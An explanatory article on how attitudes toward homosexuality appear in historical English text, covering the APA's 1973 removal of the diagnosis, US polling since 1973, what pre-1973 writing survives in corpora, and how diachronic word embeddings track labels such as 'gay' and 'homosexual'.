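# Attitudes toward homosexuality in historical text and in language models trained on it

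## What changed in 1973, and how opinion has moved since

Until December 1973, the American Psychiatric Association (APA) listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Churches taught that it was a sin and criminal law in many places punished it, so most English writing about it published before then was unfavourable. Much of that writing survives in digital form. Some researchers measure the attitudes in it decade by decade, using statistics on which words occur near each other. Others train language models only on old text and examine what those models write. Homosexuality suits both kinds of research because the older writing is mostly unfavourable, the APA reversed its position on a known date, and pollsters have asked the American public the same question about it since 1973.

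### The diagnosis and its removal

The APA lists the conditions that psychiatrists regard as disorders in its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The first edition, DSM-I (1952), classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and DSM-II (1968) reclassified it as a "sexual deviation". *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) traces these entries to the psychoanalysts who dominated American psychiatry at the time. Sigmund Freud had attributed adult homosexuality to arrested development and wrote late in life that it "cannot be classified as an illness". Most analysts of the next generation disagreed and followed Sandor Rado, a Hungarian émigré who held that heterosexuality was the only biological norm and that homosexuality was a phobic avoidance of the other sex, caused by inadequate parenting. Some claimed cures, but according to Drescher none was ever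 meaningfully verified. The analysts based their conclusions on their patients, while researchers who recruited outside the clinic, such as Alfred Kinsey and Evelyn Hooker, reached quite different ones. *Queer Theory and Biomedical Practice* connects the 1952 listing with the intense social conformity of the early Cold War, when gay men who could pass unnoticed fell under the same suspicion as hidden communists.

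Activists pressed the APA to reconsider its diagnosis of homosexuality by disrupting its annual meetings in 1970 and 1971, then won places on its panels. In 1972 a gay psychiatrist, John Fryer, addressed his colleagues in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" because he feared for his career. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The Removal of Pluto from the Class of Planets and Homosexuality*, credit these protests, rather than any single discovery, with setting off the scientific debate. Inside the APA, the debate centered on how to define a mental disorder. Robert Spitzer, who chaired the subcommittee on the issue, reviewed the other diagnoses and concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or came with a general impairment in social functioning. Homosexuality did neither, so by that definition it was not a disorder. Several other committees accepted this reasoning, and on December 15,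 1973, the Board of Trustees voted to remove the diagnosis.

Psychoanalysts who objected petitioned for a referendum of all members, which the APA held in 1974. About 10,000 members voted, and 58% upheld the trustees' decision. They voted on whether they favoured or opposed that decision, not on whether homosexuality was an illness, a distinction Drescher draws because press accounts often omit it. Even so, a large minority of voting psychiatrists would not support the removal, and professional writing did not change within a few months.

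The APA replaced the old entry in its manual with "Sexual Orientation Disturbance", which treated homosexuality as an illness in people who were distressed by their attractions and wanted to change them. In 1980, DSM-III replaced that with a similar diagnosis, "Ego Dystonic Homosexuality". Cochran, Drescher and colleagues (2014), in *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation*, describe the idea as part of the consensus-building that accompanied the removal of homosexuality from the manual. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height also had a mental disorder. The APA dropped the category in 1987. In 1990, the World Health Organization removed homosexuality as such from its International Classification of Diseases, but kept an entry for people who wished their orientation were different.

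The year 1973 is therefore an exact date for one official decision, but nearly everything else that changed has no such clear date. A collection of text that ends just before the trustees' vote includes three years of open dispute among psychiatrists but not the outcome. One that runs to 1986 also includes the outcome and a good deal of clinical writing about treating unwanted homosexuality.

### Sin, crime and illness

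For much of Western history, the authorities on homosexuality were religious, and they mostly judged it morally bad. According to Drescher, secular institutions took over many such subjects during the nineteenth century and renamed them, so that drunkenness became alcoholism and sodomy became homosexuality. The older vocabulary survived, and by the middle of the twentieth century a hostile author could present homosexuality as a sin to repent, a crime to punish, or an illness to treat. Moral framing is wording that presents it as right, wrong, sinful or disgusting, while medical framing presents it as an illness with causes, symptoms and treatment.

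Károly Mária Kertbeny, a Hungarian journalist, coined the word "homosexual" in 1869 in a treatise against a Prussian law that made sex between men a crime. He argued that the inclination was inborn and unchangeable. The psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing later adopted the term but did not share Kertbeny's tolerance. In *Psychopathia Sexualis* (1886), he allowed that a person might be born with the predisposition, but called it a congenital disease. His book did much to spread both the word and the diagnosis among doctors.

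Yet people who wanted to soften the law used the diagnosis to argue that prison made no more sense for homosexuality than for any other sickness. In the mid-twentieth century, some early gay organisations in the United States also accepted the illness model because it seemed better than condemnation for immorality, and they were willing to work with professionals who promised a cure. Other activists, who thought the diagnosis was a main source of the stigma, challenged the APA over it.

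Many texts mixed the framings, sometimes within a few lines. In 1956 Edmund Bergler, a psychoanalyst who wrote for a general audience, said he had no bias against homosexuals, whom he saw as "sick people requiring medical help", and then called them "essentially disagreeable people". This mixing makes attitudes in old text hard to measure. A score that runs only from good to bad will put Bergler close to a reformer who used the word "disease" to keep men out of jail, although the two wanted different things.

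### Public opinion from 1973 to 2026

The psychiatrists' decision in 1973 was separate from public opinion, and the best record of public opinion is the General Social Survey (GSS). NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run the survey since 1972 with samples of adults across the United States. In 1973 its interviewers first asked whether "sexual relations between two adults of the same sex" were "always wrong", "almost always wrong", "wrong only sometimes" or "not wrong at all".

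Smith (2011) reports in *Public Attitudes toward Homosexuality* that 69.7% chose "always wrong" in that first year and 10.7% chose "not wrong at all". The APA's reversal had no visible effect. The share answering "always wrong" dipped to 66.1% in 1974, climbed through the 1980s to a peak of 75.0% in 1987, and was still 72.1% in 1991. It then dropped ten points in two years and kept falling.

Smith includes people who said they did not know in the total. Other writers leave them out, which is why Baptist News Global, citing the political scientist Ryan Burge, puts the 1973 figure at about three-quarters. The table shows the difference. Its last two columns are calculated from the unweighted counts in the General Social Survey's *homosex* table, using only respondents who picked one of the four answers.

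| Year | "Always wrong", don't-knows included (Smith) | "Always wrong", four answers only | "Not wrong at all", four answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 69.7% | 74% | 11% |
| 1987 | 75.0% | 78% | 12% |
| 1991 | 72.1% | 75% | 16% |
| 2000 | 53.7% | 59% | 29% |
| 2010 | 43.5% | 45% | 42% |
| 2018 | – | 33% | 57% |
| 2022 | – | 29% | 61% |

In *Sexual morality*, Downey fits a statistical trend to the survey's answers up to 2024, its latest wave, counting "always wrong" and "almost always wrong" together. Downey finds that opposition fell by almost 50 points over the three decades after 1990 and has risen a little since 2020. The rise deserves some caution because NORC moved from face-to-face interviews to a web questionnaire during the pandemic, and since 2022 has mixed the two, with some interviews by telephone. NORC's *What's New in 2024* warns that changes in the 2021, 2022 and 2024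 results may come partly from the new methods. People may well answer a question about sex differently online than they would to an interviewer.

American opinion changed both because people changed their minds and because younger generations replaced older ones. Smith stressed generational replacement. In 2010, 26% of adults under 30 said "always wrong", against 63% of those aged 70 and over. In *The Remarkable Decline of Homophobia*, Downey tried to separate the two effects with a regression model covering 1987 to 2018, when the share who called same-sex relations wrong to any degree fell by about 46 points. With generational replacement alone, the model predicts a fall of about 12 points, and with change over time within generations alone, about 29. This is one model, and Downey gives generational replacement more weight in his later article, but it is hard to avoid the conclusion that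 a great many people who condemned homosexuality in the 1980s had stopped doing so by the 2010s. The judgments in text from before 1973 therefore reflect the point in the writers' lives when they wrote it, as well as their generation.

Since 2001, the polling company Gallup has asked a blunter question, whether gay or lesbian relations are "morally acceptable" or "morally wrong". Acceptance rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 64% in 2023 and stayed there through 2025. In May 2026 it was 62%, with 33% answering "morally wrong" (Gallup, 2026). That two-point drop is well within the question's margin of error of five points either way. The nine-point drop since 2022 is harder to attribute to chance, though 2022 was the highest reading in the series and the 2020 figure was 66%.

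Support for legal same-sex marriage has fallen in each of the last three years, from 71% to 65%, which somewhat strengthens the case for a real decline. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) attributes most of the change to Republicans. Their acceptance of gay and lesbian relations has dropped 21 points since 2022, to 35%, while Democrats' acceptance has hardly moved from 81%. Some of the decline may have little to do with homosexuality, because Gallup also found record lows in acceptance of birth control and gambling in the same poll. Overall acceptance of gay and lesbian relations, at 62%, is still far above anything Gallup recorded in the 2000s.

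Gallup asked about "homosexual behavior" up to 2004 and "homosexual relations" from 2006 to 2008, before settling on "gay or lesbian relations". NORC keeps its wording fixed so that answers can be compared across years, and one of its other questions still concerns a man who "admits that he is a homosexual". Downey points out that a phrase that may have been neutral around 1970 sounds loaded now. Wording is also a problem when questioning a language model trained on old text, because a modern phrase may be rare or missing in that text and a period phrase may imply a judgment.

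Between 1973 and 1991, the official medical classification of homosexuality changed, but the public's moral judgment of it in surveys did not. If published writing followed the same pattern, a collection of texts ending in 1973 and one ending in 1991 would differ more on whether homosexuality is an illness than on whether it is wrong. This is a guess, because the people who write books and newspapers are not a random sample of the public.

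### Old text, language models and the two questions

A corpus is a dated collection of texts that researchers use for measurement or to train a model. It might hold all the issues of one newspaper or millions of scanned books.

Word embeddings are one way to measure attitudes in a corpus. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. If writers in a given period use "homosexual" in much the same contexts as "neurotic" and "patient", the three words will have similar embeddings, even if none of the writers states that homosexuals are neurotic. To track how a word's use changes, researchers train separate embeddings on successive periods, which are called diachronic embeddings. To score a word, they choose seed words in advance, such as "good" and "bad", to mark the two ends of a scale, and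 calculate which end the word is closer to.

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, so that the words that actually come next in the corpus get higher probabilities. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Given the text "Homosexuality is a", a model trained only on psychiatric journals of the 1950s would probably favour "disorder" or "disease", and one trained on sermons would favour "sin". This training does not check whether the likely word is true or fair. A model's verdict is the evaluative word or judgment it gives when asked to complete or answer a moral prompt. The term implies nothing about whether the model believes what it says.

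The cutoff is the date after which no text is meant to enter a model's training. Commercial models have a recent cutoff. A period model has an old one because its makers train it from scratch only on text from before a stated date, and they often call it a "vintage" or "historical" model. Later text is hard to keep out. For example, a scanned Victorian novel may include an introduction from 1985. Information or wording that enters this way is called temporal leakage.

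A base model is a model that has only learned to continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions in the same style. To turn it into an assistant, developers apply post-training, a further round of training on example answers and on ratings of the model's own replies. People living now write or choose most of that material, or use a present-day model to produce it. Post-training can therefore give a model judgments that were rare in its corpus, or suppress ones that were common, so an assistant's judgments are weaker evidence about the corpus than a base model's.

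The first question is what a model would endorse on same-sex relations if its training text ended before the APA's decision of December 1973. It might give the religious, legal or medical judgement of the time, a blend of these that varied with the prompt, or occasionally the view of the dissenting minority. If it did reproduce the condemnation of its time, the second question is what that implies for models trained on today's text, whose writers may be making moral mistakes that most readers do not yet recognise.

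## What was written about homosexuality before 1973, and what survives in corpora

Embeddings and period models are trained on text that somebody wrote, a publisher printed, a library kept and a later project scanned. At several of those steps, people removed more of the favourable writing on homosexuality than of the hostile writing. A modern corpus therefore probably makes opinion look more uniform than it was.

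### Law, religion, medicine, newspapers and fiction

Parliament first made sodomy a felony, punishable by hanging, in 1533, with an Act against the "detestable and abominable vice of buggery", whether with "mankind or beast". William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* (1765–1769) trained generations of English and American lawyers, called it "the infamous crime against nature" and classed it with homicide and rape. According to Sverdlik (2024), in *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c.1780*, fifty men were hanged for it between 1805 and 1832, and the last hangings took place in 1835. Trial reports also recorded judges' opinions. After a jury convicted Oscar Wilde of "gross indecency" in 1895, the judge called it the worst case he had ever tried.

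Preachers also put sex between men in the same class as sex with animals. Samuel Danforth, a Massachusetts minister, did so in *The Cry of Sodom Enquired Into* (1674), a sermon on a young man condemned for bestiality. Most sermons were never printed, but this one was, which is why it survives.

Medical writing came later and brought the modern word "homosexuality" into use. An important early source in English was Charles Chaddock's 1892 translation of Krafft-Ebing's textbook, *Psychopathia Sexualis*. In a 1955 report, the Group for the Advancement of Psychiatry, an American professional body, described homosexual behaviour that persists in an adult as "a symptom of a severe emotional disorder". It also warned that many people, including physicians, reacted to homosexuality with "disgust, anger, and hostility", which could cloud their judgment.

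Newspapers passed these opinions on to a general audience. On December 17, 1963, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story headed "Growth of Overt Homosexuality in City Provokes Wide Concern". The reporter relied heavily on the police and on psychiatrists who said they could prevent and cure homosexuality.

Fiction was more sympathetic, within limits. Radclyffe Hall's *The Well of Loneliness* (1928) is a plea for tolerance of its lesbian heroine, whom Hall calls an "invert", a term from medical writing. Within months of publication, a London magistrate ordered the novel destroyed, but a New York court cleared it in 1929.

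### Dissent in print

Alfred Kinsey, a zoologist at Indiana University, did more than anyone to bring a different account to ordinary readers. In *Sexual Behavior in the Human Male* (1948), he and his colleagues reported from interviews with about 5,300 white American men that 37% had had at least one homosexual experience to the point of orgasm since adolescence, and that 4% had been exclusively homosexual throughout their adult lives. Statisticians objected that Kinsey had relied on volunteers and interviewed too many prisoners, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for the country. Kinsey placed men on a seven-point scale from exclusively heterosexual to exclusively homosexual. He wanted writers to apply "homosexual" to acts and experiences rather than to kinds of people, a distinction that matters for anyone who studies old text.

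Evelyn Hooker, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested the illness model directly in *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual* (Hooker, 1957). She noted that few clinicians had ever examined homosexual men who were not patients, prisoners or inmates of military disciplinary barracks. She recruited through the Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation whose members volunteered and brought their friends. She matched 30 homosexual men, one to one, with 30 heterosexual men of similar age, IQ and education, and left out anyone in therapy. Each man took the Rorschach inkblot test, which clinicians then used to diagnose homosexuality, and two tests in which he made up stories about pictures.

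Two Rorschach experts rated the 60 inkblot records on a five-point scale of adjustment without knowing which men were homosexual. One rated 22 of the homosexual men and 23 of the heterosexual men average or better, and the other rated 22 and 19 that way. Hooker then gave them the records in matched pairs and asked them to pick out the homosexual man. One was right in 17 of the 30 pairs and the other in 18; guessing would give about 15. A third expert, who worked from stories the men had told, also found no significant difference in adjustment. His ratings were not fully blind, because most of the homosexual men had revealed their homosexuality in at least one story.

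Hooker had screened out visibly disturbed men from both groups, so her results cannot show how common mental illness was among homosexual men in general. She argued that she did not need to know this, because psychiatrists claimed that homosexuality was always a symptom of disorder, and a single healthy homosexual man would refute that claim. She conceded that inkblots might miss a disturbance confined to a man's sexual life. Inkblot tests are weak evidence for any conclusion about mental health, but that objection applies equally to the psychiatrists who had been using them to diagnose homosexuality.

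In September 1957, a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that private sex between consenting men over 21 should no longer be a crime. The Wolfenden Report also rejected most of the medical judgment of homosexuality, declining to call it a disease because it was often the only "symptom" and was compatible with full mental health. The committee left the moral judgment alone and said it was not condoning private immorality. A group of English Quakers went further in *Towards a Quaker View of Sex* (1963), arguing that an affectionate sexual act was not sinful merely because it was homosexual.

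American gay men and lesbians also had a small press, which historians call the homophile press. *ONE*, founded by Mattachine members in Los Angeles, appeared in January 1953, and Pride Source puts its early circulation at nearly 2,000. *Mattachine Review* followed in 1955. In 1956 the Daughters of Bilitis, a lesbian organisation in San Francisco, started *The Ladder* with a first issue of about 175 copies. These magazines were not uniformly affirmative. *ONE*'s articles of incorporation listed the "rehabilitation of the sexual variant" among its purposes, and *Mattachine Review* published psychiatrists who considered homosexuality an illness.

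### Bentham's unpublished essay

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote more than 60 manuscript pages in English arguing for the decriminalisation of what he called "paederasty", by which he mainly meant sex between consenting men. Scholars usually date the essay to about 1785, though Sverdlik notes evidence that it could be a few years older. The *Journal of Homosexuality* first published it in 1978.

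In *Offences Against One's Self*, Bentham (1978) judges homosexuality by the test he used for every crime, whether it causes pain or danger to anyone. He argues that neither partner is hurt, because both are willing, and that nobody else has reason to be afraid, because the act involves only those who choose it. Its example can only encourage others to do something equally harmless. Montesquieu had written that the practice weakened men, and Bentham replies that it was common among Greek and Roman soldiers. Voltaire worried that it would destroy the human race if it became general, and Bentham answers that the food supply limits population far more than desire does. He adds that celibacy would do the same damage, so anyone who burned paederasts for the sake of population ought to roast monks over a slow fire.

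Bentham knew that readers would accuse him of sharing the taste he defended, and he kept the essay to himself. His later writings on the subject took even longer to appear. According to The Conversation's *200 year old text sheds light on Uganda's homophobic bill*, they were held in University College London's manuscript collection for almost two centuries before their first full publication in 2014.

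Even if Bentham had published in 1785, a simple word count might well have classed him as an opponent of the acts he wanted to legalise, because he calls them "abominations", "this kind of filthiness" and a "perverted taste". Sverdlik suggests that Bentham may have felt he had to mouth conventional attitudes because he had thought of publishing. Similarly, Hooker could not dispute that homosexuality was pathological without repeatedly writing "homosexual" and "pathology" close together, so a method based on which words occur near each other can easily miss her argument.

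The essay is also awkward to date. A corpus organised by year of publication places it in 1978, after American psychiatrists had changed their diagnosis. A corpus that selects authors by year of death would include it with writing from 1832 or earlier, although the public could not have read it then.

### From writer to corpus

Bentham's silence shows how fear kept people from publishing, even before a censor was involved. One of Hooker's subjects had been a college teacher for many years when the police found him in suspicious circumstances with another man, and his career ended within minutes. People with so much to lose often wrote under false names, if they wrote at all. The American sociologist Edward Sagarin published *The Homosexual in America* (1951) as Donald Webster Cory. E. M. Forster finished a first version of *Maurice*, a novel in which two men end up happily together, in 1914,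 but he would not let it be published in his lifetime, and it came out in 1971. Doctors, judges and clergymen could write about the same subject under their own names and gain professionally from it.

Censorship was the next obstacle. In the United States the Comstock laws barred obscene matter from the mail, which a small magazine with scattered subscribers depended on. In 1954 the postmaster of Los Angeles refused to send out several hundred copies of *ONE*'s October issue, which included an article by the magazine's lawyer on what it was not allowed to print. The Ninth Circuit's *One, Incorporated v. Olesen* (1957) lists the three items the trial court objected to: a short story called "Sappho Remembered", a satirical poem, and an advertisement for a Swiss gay magazine. The trial court found the story obscene because it was "lustfully stimulating to the homosexual reader".

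The appeals court upheld the ban, while remarking that morals "are not static like the everlasting hills". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *One, Inc. v. Olesen*, the judge who wrote the opinion called the story "cheap pornography" and held that homosexuality could be discussed only from a "scientific, historical and critical point of view". That phrase also appears in *ONE*'s articles of incorporation. In *One, Incorporated, v. Olesen* (January 13, 1958), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in a single paragraph, with no reasoning beyond a citation of its recent obscenity ruling in *Roth v. United States*.

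The postmaster returned the copies, so he only delayed the issue. The larger effect was probably on what editors dared to print. The appeals court's standard allowed a clinical account of lesbianism in the mail but might have barred a love story about two women. Until 1958, the law favoured the medical framing regardless of what people believed.

Much of what did reach print avoids the obvious words. Blackstone approved of the English practice of treating sodomy, even in indictments, as "a crime not fit to be named". Newspapers wrote of "unnatural offences" and "morals charges", and Krafft-Ebing put his most explicit passages in Latin. A search for "homosexual" misses all of this, and finds almost nothing in English before the 1890s, when the word was new. A search for "gay" returns mostly unrelated text, because in most old text the word means cheerful. Researchers can add euphemisms to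 their searches, but these also bring in unrelated text, since a term like "morals charge" covers other offences too.

Libraries then decided what to keep and who could find it. The British Museum kept many sexual books in a restricted collection, the Private Case, and left them out of its general catalogue until the 1960s. Research libraries routinely bought bound law reports and medical journals, but few subscribed to magazines like *The Ladder* when they were new. Mass scanning projects began with the collections of large libraries, so the scans reflected those libraries' choices. Much of the homophile press has since been digitised, but largely for subscription databases that historians use and model builders cannot simply download.

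Copyright removes a different part of the record. In the United States, books published before 1931 are free to use. The status of those published from 1931 to 1963 depends on whether the owner renewed the copyright, which has to be checked title by title. Nearly everything published with a copyright notice from 1964 to 1977 is protected for 95 years. Whether training a model on protected books requires permission is still disputed. A developer who avoids the dispute by using only books published before 1931 can include Blackstone, Danforth, Chaddock's translation and *The Well of Loneliness*, but not Kinsey or Hooker. That corpus would meet a 1973 cutoff but contain very little of the argument leading up to that date.

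### The same years in two vocabularies

*Language use before and after Stonewall* (Motschenbacher, 2020) comes closest to a controlled test of what insiders' writing adds. In June 1969, a police raid on Stonewall, a New York bar, set off six days of riots that many people treat as the start of the modern gay movement. Motschenbacher collected first-person stories by men attracted to men about life before 1969, and divided them by when the men told them. The earlier corpus has 70 narratives and about 160,000 words. The later one, mostly from the 1970s to the 1990s, has 95 narratives and about 406,000 words.

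He used software to find keywords, meaning words significantly more frequent in one corpus than in the other. He then listed the words that tended to appear within four words of "homosexual", "normal", "gay" and "straight", and read each passage containing "normal". The table gives the frequency of each label. The rates below ten are calculated from his raw counts.

| Word | Earlier narratives, per 100,000 words | Later narratives, per 100,000 words |
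|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 160.0 | 62.3 |
| normal | 54.4 | 9.4 |
| gay | 6.3 | 319.5 |
| straight | 2.5 | 48.5 |

In the earlier stories, "normal" usually meant heterosexual, and the men used it against themselves. One said, "I don't begrudge normal people their feeling against homosexuals." They used "homosexual" for people, often in statements about who they were. In the later stories it more often described an experience or a feeling, much as Kinsey had recommended, and "gay" replaced it as the name for a person. The earlier men also used "I" and "me" more and wrote a good deal about sexual acts, while the later men wrote "we" and used words such as "community", "movement" and "liberation". Yet Motschenbacher found only one passage in the later stories that applied "normal" to a gay person.

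Both groups describe the same decades, so the change is in how the men told their stories, not in the events. A memoir written in 1985 about 1955 is therefore poor evidence of how anyone talked in 1955.

The two corpora differ in their sources as well as their dates. Motschenbacher found no anthologies of such stories from before Stonewall, so he had to scan them from other books, mostly medical ones. Forty of the 70 come from a single psychiatric study, George Henry's *Sex Variants* (1941). Motschenbacher dates the earlier narratives to the 1940s through the 1960s, but 13 are from a 1908 book. Another 12 are from a British book, although the corpus is meant to be American. The earlier men were mostly answering a researcher's questions, while the later ones were mostly talking to sympathetic editors, and this may well have affected whether they used the word "homosexual".

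The original edition of Henry's study includes a glossary of homosexual slang by Gershon Legman that lists "gay". The word was therefore in use by 1941, at least in some circles, even though Henry's subjects hardly used it in their interviews. This fits the view of the linguist William Leap, who in *William Leap on his book, Language Before Stonewall* (2020) doubts the familiar story that gay language before 1969 was a secret code that outsiders would not have recognised.

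These men may have privately accepted what the doctors said. *Language Before Stonewall* quotes the novelist Edmund White, who was at the Stonewall riots and recalled that only a small number of gay people before 1969 had much pride in their homosexuality. The rest, he wrote, "defined our homosexuality in negative terms". Adding more insiders' text to a corpus would bring in new words and some open dissent, but also much of the same condemnation.

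### Published words and what people believed

Word counts from a dated corpus are good evidence of what people could print at the time and what readers were likely to come across, but weaker evidence of how many people agreed. A psychiatrist who wrote ten books counts ten times as much as one who wrote a single book, and someone who never published doesn't count. Unless the researcher adjusts for circulation, an article in *The Ladder* counts as much as one of the same length in a national newspaper. Word counts also cannot distinguish a belief that everyone held from one that only its supporters could safely express.

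Polls suggest that the hostility in print partly reflected public opinion and was not only a product of censorship. In a CBS News survey broadcast in 1967, two out of three Americans said they viewed homosexuals with disgust, discomfort or fear, and in 1973 most respondents to the General Social Survey still condemned same-sex relations. But there is little usable polling from before the 1960s. For earlier decades, researchers can compare different kinds of text, such as sermons and private letters, but they can't check the result against an independent measure of public opinion.

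These gaps matter less for predicting what a period model will write, because that depends on its training text and not on what the public believed. If the training text includes three editions of Blackstone but not Bentham's essay disagreeing with him, the model's output will reflect that imbalance.

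## How word embeddings trace the changing labels

Diachronic embeddings condense a century of English sentences containing "homosexual" or "gay" into one list of numbers, or vector, per word for each period. These vectors are good for detecting that a word's use has changed, but less reliable as a guide to attitudes toward the people it names, especially for a word like "gay", which once meant cheerful.

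### From text to vectors

Many later studies follow the procedure that Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) set out in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*. Their largest corpus was the English-language part of Google Books, about 850 billion words from 1800 to 1999. They also used the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA), which has only about 410 million words from 1810 to 2009 but keeps a steady balance of genres.

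The first step is to sort the text by date, usually into decades. Shorter periods allow a change to be dated more precisely but leave fewer examples of each word. *Characterizing Linguistic Shifts in Croatian News via Diachronic Word Embeddings* (Dukić, Barić and colleagues, 2025) could use five-year periods because its corpus had 9.5 million news articles from just 25 years. Decades are awkward for the history of homosexuality because a vector for the 1970s mixes four years of writing from before the American Psychiatric Association's vote with six years from after it.

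The next step is training, most often with skip-gram with negative sampling, or word2vec. In Hamilton and colleagues' version, each word has a vector of 300 numbers. A program moves through the text and pairs each word with every word up to four places away on either side. It adjusts the numbers to make these real pairs more probable and randomly drawn pairs less probable. As a result, words with similar surroundings get similar vectors.

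Researchers compare two vectors, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors number by number, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A word's nearest neighbours are the words with the highest cosine similarity to it.

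"Neighbour" is slightly misleading because it refers to words used in similar contexts, even if they rarely occur together. "Premarital" can be a near neighbour of "homosexual" because both often come before "sex" or "relations". Linguists call words that occur together collocates. "Disease" could be a frequent collocate of "homosexual" without being one of its nearest neighbours.

### Aligning the decades

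Training involves chance, so two runs can produce the same arrangement of words turned to a different angle. The cosine similarities within each decade are unaffected, but a word's vector from one decade cannot be compared directly with its vector from another. Hamilton and colleagues solve this with a technique called orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation that best fits one decade onto the next:

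$$R^{(t)} = \arg\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I} \left\| Q W^{(t)} - W^{(t+1)} \right\|_F$$

Here W⁽ᵗ⁾ is a table of the word vectors for decade t, with one column per word, and Q is a candidate rotation. The double bars denote the mismatch that remains after Q is applied to the earlier decade, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. R⁽ᵗ⁾ is the Q that makes this mismatch smallest. The condition QᵀQ = I allows rotations and reflections but no stretching, so the similarities between words within the earlier decade stay the same.

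A small example, with invented numbers and two dimensions instead of 300, shows why this is necessary. In the later decade, training happens to rotate the whole arrangement of words by 90 degrees, and "gay" also changes its meaning.

| Word | Earlier decade | Later decade | Earlier decade after alignment | Cosine similarity across decades, after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheerful | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
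| homosexual | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1.00 |
| gay | (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.96, 0.28) | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.54 |

Without alignment, "cheerful" has a similarity of 0 to its own earlier vector, as though its meaning had changed completely. After alignment, only "gay" shows a change. Comparisons between two words in the same decade need no alignment. The similarity of "gay" to "cheerful" falls from 0.96 to 0.28, while its similarity to "homosexual" rises from 0.28 to 0.96.

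The example assumes that thousands of other words, not shown, kept their places, so that the best-fitting rotation is 90 degrees. If these three words were the whole vocabulary, the best fit would be a rotation of about 108 degrees, and "cheerful" and "homosexual" would appear to have moved too. The method therefore depends on most words keeping their meanings. If a whole vocabulary shifts together, alignment can hide part of the change.

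### "Gay" as the standard example

"Gay" is a popular test case because its change of meaning is large and well documented. Hamilton and colleagues included it among 28 known shifts that a sound method should detect. They expected it to move toward "homosexual" and "lesbian" and away from "happy" and "showy", starting around 1950, a date they estimated from the *Oxford English Dictionary*. (An earlier version of their paper used the wrong start date for "gay", which they later corrected.)

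On Google Books, word2vec got the direction of every shift right, and 89% of the shifts were statistically significant. On the much smaller COHA, it got 87.5% of the directions right, but only half of the shifts were significant. The researchers also searched for the words that had moved farthest in fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s, without specifying any in advance. "Gay" was in the top ten for two of the three methods.

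*Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?* (2016), a companion paper by the same researchers, compares two ways of measuring how far a word has moved between two decades. The first is the cosine distance between the word's aligned vectors, as in the example above. The second takes the word's 25 nearest neighbours from each decade and measures how much the word's similarities to them changed. "Gay" changed more on the neighbour measure, as did "virus" and "cell", which gained new meanings from technology. "Actually" and "promise", whose uses shifted more gradually, changed more on the first measure.

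In *Empowering Interdisciplinary Insights with Dynamic Graph Embedding Trajectories*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) returned to the Google Books vectors. They linked each word to its 20 nearest neighbours in each period and trained new vectors on the resulting network. In the new vectors, "gay" moves from happiness toward homosexuality between the 1970s and the 1990s, well after the dictionary's date and even longer after the 1941 glossary of homosexual slang that lists the word. Books probably lagged behind speech, and because a word's vector reflects all its uses, a new sense has to become common before it can shift the vector.

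They also found "gay" close to "forlorn" and "ugly" in the 1970s, and read this as a sign of society's struggle with homosexuality. A simpler explanation is that these neighbours may be left over from the old sense of "gay". Opposites often have similar vectors because writers use them in the same places. A room or a face, for example, can be gay or forlorn, pretty or ugly. The neighbours are therefore weak evidence of hostility to gay people.

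### Six labels over 150 years

*The evolution of LGBT labelling words* (Shi and Lei, 2019) uses word embeddings to trace the meanings of "homosexual", "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "transgender" and "queer" from the 1860s to the 2000s. Shi and Lei relate the shifts to social and cultural changes, and their references include a medical journal's report on the APA's 1973 decision. Covering all six labels is an advantage over following "gay" alone, but the labels have very different histories in print.

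| Label | Older use in print | Problem for a long comparison |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | New to English in the 1890s | No vector in the first decades |
| lesbian | From the island of Lesbos | Software that ignores capitals merges the two senses |
| gay | Cheerful or showy; also a surname | The old sense dominates the early vectors |
| bisexual | Having both male and female organs, as many plants do | Early neighbours may come from botany |
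| transgender | A word of the later twentieth century | Most of the 150 years are empty |
| queer | Odd; also slightly unwell, as in "feeling queer" | Illness words may have nothing to do with homosexuality |

People can also use a label in a new sense for years before that sense becomes common in print. The National Archives' *queer history a history of queer* reproduces a 1934 letter in which a man named Cyril tells another man, Billy, "I have only been queer since I came to London about two years ago". The letter survives in a Metropolitan Police file and would not appear in a corpus of published books. The decade in which a word's vector shifts is therefore a better guide to when a use became common in print than to when people adopted it.

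Linking shifts to particular events is even harder. The aftermath of the Stonewall riots, the psychiatrists' vote and the growth of a legal gay press all affected writing in the 1970s, but the decade has only one vector for each word. If the vector for "homosexual" moved between the 1960s and the 1970s, the timing would fit any of these events. Yearly vectors from a large newspaper could narrow the choice, but they would show only that the change came after a given event.

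### Illness words near "homosexual"

If the medical framing was as common before 1973 as the surviving texts suggest, "homosexual" should have been close to words such as "neurotic" in mid-century vectors and moved away from them later. The available lists of nearest words start too late to show when that happened. Jin and colleagues report that "gay", "homosexual" and "lesbian" were strongly associated with "clubs" and "dance" in the 1970s and 1980s, which they connect with the growth of gay bars. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* lists the ten words closest to the average vector for its LGBTQ labels in the *New York Times* of 1986, which include "premarital", "abortion" and "promiscuity" but no illness words.

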